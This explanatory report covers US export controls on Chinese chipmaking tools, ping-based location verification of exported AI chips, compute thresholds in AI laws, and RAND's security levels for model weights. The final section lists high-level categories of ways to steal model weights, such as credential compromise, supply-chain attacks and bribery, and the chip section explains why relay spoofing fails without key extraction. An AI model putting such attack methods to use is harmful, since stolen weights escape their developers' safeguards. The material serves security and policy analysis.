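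Brown and Khan recommend a complete ban on exports of immersion DUV machines to China, including Nikon's, and tighter limits on parts and servicing. They say that if the Netherlands and Japan refuse to join, Washington could impose the ban alone by claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines that rely on American technology. Khan proposed largely the same thing in 2021, so the new report is not independent support for the idea. But he has changed his mind about diversion. In 2021 he thought Chinese companies were unlikely to divert equipment from older fabs to advanced ones, because the machines are large, delicate and hard to move. The new report describes several ways to do it, such as upgrading an old production line or sending half-finished wafers from one fab to another.

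### Policy at the end of 2026

Washington has meanwhile loosened its rules on finished chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip well above the old limits, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Selling chips while restricting tools is closer to CSET's original advice than the 2022 rules were. But Khan wanted to sell chips to keep China dependent, which works only if China can't make its own, so the treatment of DUV machines now matters more. Brown argues that the United States can cut off remote access at any time and refuse the next shipment of chips, but has very little leverage over chips that China makes for itself.

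Congress is considering the ban that CTS wants in the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill from April 2026. By late November it had become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026). It would ban all sales of immersion scanners to China, and the Senate version would also end servicing of the machines already there. @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous writer on lithography, opposes the bill and complains that nobody in government has addressed what will happen to the roughly 350 machines in China once ASML has to abandon them. The question is fair, because Khan suggested in 2021 that machines without outside support could take years to fall into disrepair, which would also give Chinese engineers years to learn to maintain them.

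Nvidia's position in Washington became more awkward in November, when McFaul wrote of a "recent Jensen Huang/Nvidia scandal", naming the company's chief executive, as Trump travelled to China. McFaul mentioned it only in passing, and his remark is not evidence that the rules on chip sales changed.

The elections that month gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks there are probably majorities in both parties for restoring and strengthening export controls and for acting against chip smuggling. A separate bill would need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, an override would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. The defence bill is much harder for a president to veto, so it is the more promising route for the MATCH Act. But the new members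 do not take their seats until January 2027. If the current Congress leaves the Act out of the final defence bill, the Act's sponsors will have to introduce it again.

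## Verifying where exported AI chips are

An export licence for AI chips names a buyer and a destination, but the officials who grant it seldom learn where the chips end up. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress as saying that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the initial export. Smugglers often sell to a shell company in a country the controls do not cover, then ship the goods on. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

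Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought in about 140,000 advanced chips in 2024. That would be about 10 per cent of China's capacity for training AI, and higher estimates reach 40 per cent. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia says the diversion found so far is insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. This disagreement is hard to settle without knowing where the chips are.

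Location verification checks by technical means whether an exported chip is where its owner says it is. The leading method times a message exchanged with the chip. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

### How a round trip limits distance

The check, which engineers call delay-based or ping-based verification, has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and records which key belongs to which chip.
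2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends back the result.
4. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip (or someone with its key) replied.
5. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal. The chip cannot be farther away than that.

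Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server's signal in 10 milliseconds, the signal and reply together covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, that range includes Kuala Lumpur but falls well short of mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

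Radio and laser links carry signals faster than fibre, at nearly 300,000 km a second. A cautious inspector would use that figure, which widens the 10-millisecond circle to 1,500 km and cuts the minimum for Shenzhen to about 17 milliseconds, but the two cities are still easy to tell apart.

Real measurements are less exact because cables take detours and both the routers and the signing add delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius at fibre speed. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another news site. Twenty miles, equivalent to about a third of a millisecond of delay, is usually precise enough to identify a country but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

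All these errors make the chip look farther away than it is, and so does deliberate delay. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes the same point that tampering looks suspicious because it expands the area where the chip could be. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and leaves a small computer behind to receive the challenges. The computer can't sign them, so it must forward each one to Shenzhen and wait for the reply, and the delay exposes the smuggler. The trick works only if the smuggler can copy the key out of the chip, because then the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the challenges itself.

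The method therefore depends on keys that a skilled owner can't extract, even in a laboratory with plenty of time. It also needs enough servers in the right places. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a check there would need a server close by and a reply within about a millisecond.

Officials also need a rule for chips that do not respond to location checks. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, but a hospital or bank may also have good reasons to keep its computers offline. A workable rule might require an inspection after a few weeks without a response. A smuggled chip may be out of reach by then, although officials could still refuse the buyer's next order.

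### What three research groups proposed in 2024

The idea reached Washington largely through think tanks. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compared several ways of locating chips and judged delay-based schemes the most promising. Regulators could use the results to decide where to send investigators and to find stolen or missing chips. IAPS also stressed that the method had to be secure against chip owners with a strong motive to give false answers.

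RAND's working paper on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, which are features built into a chip to enforce rules about its use, was more ambitious. One such mechanism was offline licensing, under which a chip would periodically need a new digital licence to keep working at full capacity. Another would fix which other chips a chip could exchange data with at high speed, so that a buyer of many small batches could not combine them into a supercomputer. RAND's researchers saw such features as a possible reason to exempt chips from export licensing, which would have given manufacturers an incentive to build them.

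"Secure, Governable Chips", from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covered the widest range of uses. It argued that the approach was feasible because many chips, including AI chips, already contained much of the necessary security technology, though this technology would need strengthening to resist a determined owner.

The IAPS proposal makes the fewest demands on the hardware and has been the quickest to build. It needs a protected key, some software and a network of servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in September 2025 that the method had already been demonstrated successfully on Nvidia's H100. CSET concluded in September 2026 that this ping method cost less than the alternatives in the bill before Congress, such as inspections. RAND's mechanisms would require changing how the chip operates, and a mistake could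 disable an honest customer's data centre. Onni Aarne worked on both the IAPS and the CNAS papers, so the confidence in on-chip security that both express does not come from two independent teams.

### From the AI Action Plan to the defence bill

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told agencies to explore using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. It also called for closer monitoring of exported chips where the risk of diversion is high, and for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. The plan did not impose any duty on chipmakers.

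A bill to require location verification was already before Congress. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, had introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May, and Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require verification on every chip the bill covered.

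Later versions were looser. In July 2025 the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) made the ping method optional, alongside periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, and any other method Commerce might accept. It also extended the deadline to a year. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the text as light regulation that does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that lets Commerce waive some rules to protect American competitiveness.

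Commerce could therefore meet the law's terms with inspections alone. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and it means Commerce's choice after enactment would matter more than the committee's unanimous vote.

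The Act would cost the government very little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It estimates that the bill's new mandate would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, but this figure covers only companies that don't need an export licence and would have to supply information when asked. It leaves out what Nvidia would pay to build and run a verification system, because the budget office does not count licence conditions as mandates.

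The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final version of the annual defence bill. The same package includes the MATCH Act, whose ban on servicing Chinese machines has been softened to a permit requirement, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. Her anonymous sources said that the three bills had changed very little. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got a different chip measure removed from the defence bill.

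Eastland describes the surviving requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If the final text keeps the "or", Commerce will still be able to choose inventory monitoring instead of location pings.

### What Nvidia has built

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own engineers seem to have disagreed. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical details with them. They never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

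Nvidia had developed much of the technology by then. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The company released it as Fleet Intelligence, a tool for managing data centres. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a program that collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only the two newer generations provide signed proof of a chip's identity.

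Nvidia first used commercial pressure to spread the tool. In November 2026 it reportedly told cloud companies in South-East Asia that they would have to enrol to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November it said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it aims to help combat "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion".

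Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that the number is growing, but no outsider has checked the count. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how audits will establish location. The investigative group C4ADS found A100 and H100 chips on smuggling routes, but the A100 is too old for the tool and the H100 lacks the signed proof. Above all, the companies that agreed to install the tool are the least likely to be hiding something, so a legal duty would matter most for those that have not agreed.

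### Security, trust and wider uses

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale, that users could route location signals through proxies, and that beacons in chips would give attackers a new target. The proxy objection is wrong for timed, signed challenges, because a detour through a proxy lengthens the delay. The security objection is more serious, because any program that reports to an outside server can have flaws, and a database of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to a thief or a foreign military. Defenders reply that a delay-based check can confirm a location without sending any of the customer's data, but somebody still has to keep the list of locations.

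Hoefer is also right that location alone shows little about how a chip is used. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one, and the ping looks the same in both cases. Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad don't need to smuggle chips. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a separate Commerce rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for some shipments to data centres that supply these companies.

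China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a customer's system. Nvidia denies it, and has long campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. This is an overstatement, because the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, and does not ban one. That may not reassure customers in other countries, and if enough of them choose chips without tracking, Washington will see less of the market than before.

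Even supporters of location checks expect them to lead to stronger controls. IAPS wrote that regulators might later be able to remotely lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, once the mechanisms existed. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Supporters can fairly answer that Congress would have to pass that requirement separately, and that the present bill only helps officials find a diverted chip. But a foreign buyer who expects to own the hardware for five years has reason to consider what the next Congress might do.

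### Did the research influence the bill?

The July 2025 draft refers to "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server". Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, also uses the term "landmark" for these servers. A general interest in tracking would not produce so close a match, and the IAPS paper came out a year before the bill. However, network engineers called their reference servers landmarks long before anyone applied the idea to export controls, so the drafters could have got the term from any competent adviser.

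The House committee on competition with China credits its own report on DeepSeek's use of restricted Nvidia chips with prompting the Chip Security Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee's chairman also cited the AI Action Plan, but that cannot have prompted the bill, which was introduced two months earlier. The committee's account does not mention a think tank or say that any researcher helped draft the bill.

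Rival explanations are also strong, at least for the timing. In the month of the committee vote, prosecutors charged three people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, has been under criminal investigation over suspected smuggling, though it denies wrongdoing.

Research probably helped persuade the sponsors that a cheap technical check was possible, at a time when the industry would not say so publicly. The scandals better explain why the bill advanced, and successive drafts moved away from the method IAPS favoured. Foster's licensing plan may turn out to be better evidence of influence. It closely resembles RAND's offline licensing, a much more distinctive idea than timing a signal, and the plan's text will be easier to compare with the paper.

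## Training compute as a legal threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps that computers perform while training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The EU, California and New York have each adopted one, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025.

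### Why researchers proposed it

A regulator that wants to examine dangerous models has to identify them, preferably before release. Testing every model thoroughly would cost too much, and nobody knows before release how many users a model will have. The GovAI paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was the best first filter available.

Their main reason was that compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if they fail when widely used. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

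Compute also has practical advantages. A developer has to plan its chips and training data before training starts, so it can estimate the total compute by then. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. The cost of reaching a threshold also keeps small companies outside the rules. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶, assuming a low rental price.

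*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the broader case for governing AI through compute. Large computing clusters are easier to detect than data or algorithms, chips can be counted and withheld, and very few companies make them. Five of the paper's 19 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation and four listed GovAI. OpenAI staff may have supported the idea because they knew it was workable, but their employer also had an interest in the form regulation took.

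Other regulators already use simple filters of this kind. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the US Environmental Protection Agency begins some risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Heim and Koessler wanted a compute threshold to work the same way. Crossing it would trigger notification and closer study, and the results would mostly determine which safeguards the developer needed. They did not want to use it for problems such as discrimination or copyright infringement, which small models can also cause.

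### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate for a language model needs the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is:

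6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and 38 per cent of the US threshold of 10²⁶. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 per cent. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

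A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed achieved. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, in the middle of the usual range, that cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and almost six months to reach 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues say the two methods normally agree within a factor of two, and they recommend that developers report both, because a large gap could reveal under-reporting.

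When a developer publishes too little for outsiders to use either method, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. In its tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold, as the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. A regulator therefore needs figures from the developer or its cloud provider.

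### The thresholds in each law

| Rule | Training compute | Further test | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Reports to the government on training plans, security and the results of adversarial tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
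| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None, though the provider can contest the classification | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Reports on models and serious incidents; larger developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
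| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU also uses a lower threshold to decide which models count as general-purpose. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* puts it at 10²³ FLOP, provided that the model can do many kinds of task. Providers of such models must document them and comply with copyright rules, and heavier duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP.

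Training a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations creates a legal presumption that it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think a provider usually learns this shortly before the main training run, when it commits the chips. The provider can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, although this is hard to show before the model exists.

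The EU threshold is now backed by penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

### Where the numbers came from

The two 2024 papers came too late to be the source of the federal or EU threshold. President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December, so Heim and Koessler were defending thresholds that governments had already chosen.

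*Frontier AI Regulation*, an earlier paper by GovAI's Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, is a better candidate for the source of the American figure. Published in July 2023, it gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a possible threshold, and the order used the same number three months later. But the order gives no source for the figure, and officials could easily have reached it independently, since it is a round number just above the compute used to train the largest models of the time. RAND reportedly helped to draft the order, but that does not show who chose the number.

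The origin of the EU figure is also unclear. Erben and colleagues, experts working for the Commission's own science service, say only that 10²⁵ was "likely established" to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. This fits Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. If even these experts had to infer the reason, there is probably no public document that credits a think tank with the figure.

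California's threshold has a much clearer origin, because SB 53 copies the executive order's wording almost exactly: "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". New York later amended its law to bring it closer to California's. The state thresholds are therefore good evidence that legislators copied the federal order, but at most indirect evidence that GovAI influenced them.

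### How many models will cross the lines

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how quickly this will happen. Iyngkarran Kumar did the work with GovAI's Sam Manning while he was a fellow there.

They first projected the world's total use of compute for AI. Past data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while another forecast suggested 3.4 times. They averaged the two, giving the lower figure three times as much weight, and got 4.1. They then assumed that training released models would take 40 per cent of this compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and running finished models.

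Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among individual models. They assumed that the largest model each year would use between 5 and 50 per cent of it. Between 2017 and 2023, models in each size range together used about ten times as much compute as those in the range ten times smaller, so around 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They assumed this pattern would continue and filled each size range with models until its share of compute ran out. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

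| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The table gives the median and, in brackets, the 90 per cent range. Epoch AI's public list, which stops around the middle of 2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵, almost exactly halfway between the medians for the ends of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that two of them are also above 10²⁶, and it could not rule out that another 22 models are above 10²⁵. The list ends too early to test the forecast for the end of 2026, which is 77 models above 10²⁵ and 24 above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning built their forecast on Epoch AI's data, so its agreement with the list is weaker evidence than a match with independent data would be.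 Epoch AI separately expects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by 2030.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than the ranges show. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range, but they had built the method using data from those same years. The ranges also don't account for models missing from the database. Erben and colleagues' projections for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵.

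The number of regulated models could also differ from the number of large ones. The EU law would not cover a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, but it might cover a company that modifies someone else's model. Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would make a regulator's workload easier to plan, but developers would find it harder to predict whether their next model would be covered.

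### What the compute count misses

The oldest objection to compute thresholds is that training becomes more efficient. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a developer in 2026 could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 with only 2.5 × 10²⁵, well below the American threshold. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually across the industry, which is different from a developer deliberately evading the rule. This is true, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous whether or not its developer meant to evade the rule.

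Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to study new capabilities when they first appear should raise the threshold as the largest models grow, while one that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. A single threshold cannot do both, and Erben and colleagues favour the first aim because lowering the threshold would bring in many older models. They suggest handling the spread of known capabilities mainly by other means.

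A newer problem is the compute a model uses at run time, known as inference compute. A finished model can write out long chains of reasoning or produce many answers and choose the best, which uses more inference compute without adding to the training total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that heavy use of such techniques might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶, and finds that no existing threshold attaches duties to inference.

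The main limit is that many of these techniques stop helping after a point. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching that point. Cost is another limit, because every question needs the extra compute. A company could not cheaply offer a small model with this much reasoning to millions of people, but an attacker may need only a few good answers. Adding inference compute to the threshold would be difficult, since nobody knows before release how much users will buy.

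Training after the main run is easier to count, and expert advice on it changed quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run (pre-training), because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent and was impractical to track. They also doubted that later improvements would let a model catch up with one pre-trained on far more compute. Developers then began to release models with much more reasoning training. By 2025 Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly updates the released model's parameters, unless a specific exception applied. They said they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. The EU Act's explanatory text and SB 53 both count later training, so this objection is weaker against the laws than against the original proposal.

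Reusing other models is harder to deal with. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to stay below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained one. Distillation raises the same difficulty, because the developer of the smaller model does not pay for the larger one's training. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

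A regulator also has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests treating a company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold. Removing a model's safety training takes far less compute, so a small modification could make a model much more dangerous without it counting as a new one.

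### Evaluations, reviews and tests of the developer

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by arguing that the threshold is only the first step. A harmless large model can pass its evaluations and avoid further duties. This works well for models that the threshold covers unnecessarily, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be evaluated.

The EU has a partial remedy. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can designate further models based on criteria such as their number of users or access to tools. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another JRC study, which proposes ways to measure how many people use a model. These measures would help identify widely used models trained with modest compute, but would do little about dangerous models with few users.

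The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 10²⁶ would cover 81 models at the end of 2028, about as many as 10²⁵ would cover at the end of 2026. A tenfold increase would keep the number down for only about two years, so the regular reviews matter more than the first increase.

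The Commission has so far kept the 10²⁵ threshold. It seems to have made more use of the JRC experts' advice on measurement. According to Erben and colleagues' study, the expert group contributed to the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Those guidelines let providers estimate compute from either the hardware or the model's design, the two methods the study sets out. Epoch AI's researchers had described both methods in 2022, so the match alone does not prove influence, but the experts' formal role makes it likely. Heim co-wrote the JRC study and both 2024 papers, so he is a plausible link between GovAI's work and the EU rules, but the three publications are not independent support for compute thresholds.

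Rules based on the developer avoid some of the problems with counting compute. A company's revenue does not depend on whether its model gained its abilities in pre-training, in later training or at run time. California and New York use a revenue test alongside the compute threshold. But a well-funded laboratory with few customers could build a very capable model and still fall below the revenue threshold.

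Anthropic, which makes Claude, has proposed a test that would cover such a laboratory. Its June framework, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would apply federal rules to developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework.

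Most criticism of the bill has focused on its compute threshold. The bill classes models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says the threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He argues that leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

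Sacks is right that 10²⁵ no longer separates the leading developers from the rest. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10²⁵ training run, which they estimated at $7 million, would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026, which many start-ups can afford. But Anthropic's June framework would exempt a start-up below both financial limits regardless of how much compute it used. Keeping those limits in the bill therefore matters more for small companies than whether Congress chooses 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

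## RAND's security levels for model weights

Anyone who steals a trained model's weights (its learned parameters) can run the model on their own computers, which gets around both compute thresholds and export controls. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) proposed a scale for how well a developer protects its weights, from SL1, which should keep out amateurs, to SL5, which might keep out the world's most capable intelligence services.

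### Why stolen weights matter to governments

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words. Someone who steals a model's weights therefore gets the trained model for little more than the cost of running it. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account, but it has no control over a stolen copy. A country that can't buy enough advanced chips to train a leading model might still have enough to run a stolen one.

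Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights, but these may not be strong enough, because most of the harm would fall on the public if a stolen model helped someone build a weapon. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), adds that a company in a race may see security as a delay, and may spend less on it if it expects its rivals to spend less too.

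RAND, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The security levels do not apply to models whose developers publish the weights, because there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download. Strong security is therefore most valuable while the guarded models are much more capable than the public ones.

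### How RAND built the scale

Sella Nevo, now director of RAND's CAST, wrote the report with four RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. An interim paper came out in 2023.

*Securing AI Model Weights* draws on academic papers, government guidance and reports of past attacks, but mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Six were national security officials, six were security experts from industry, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four had once worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. More than half therefore knew the companies from inside. They could provide facts that outsiders lack, but relying on them also gave the companies' staff considerable say in what counts as good security.

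The authors sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. They then listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising login credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI
- reaching well-protected data or networks, for example by eavesdropping
- entering buildings or tampering with machines
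- attacking through suppliers
- using people, for example through bribery or extortion

Criminals or governments have used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. For a few advanced methods, the evidence is testimony from several experts.

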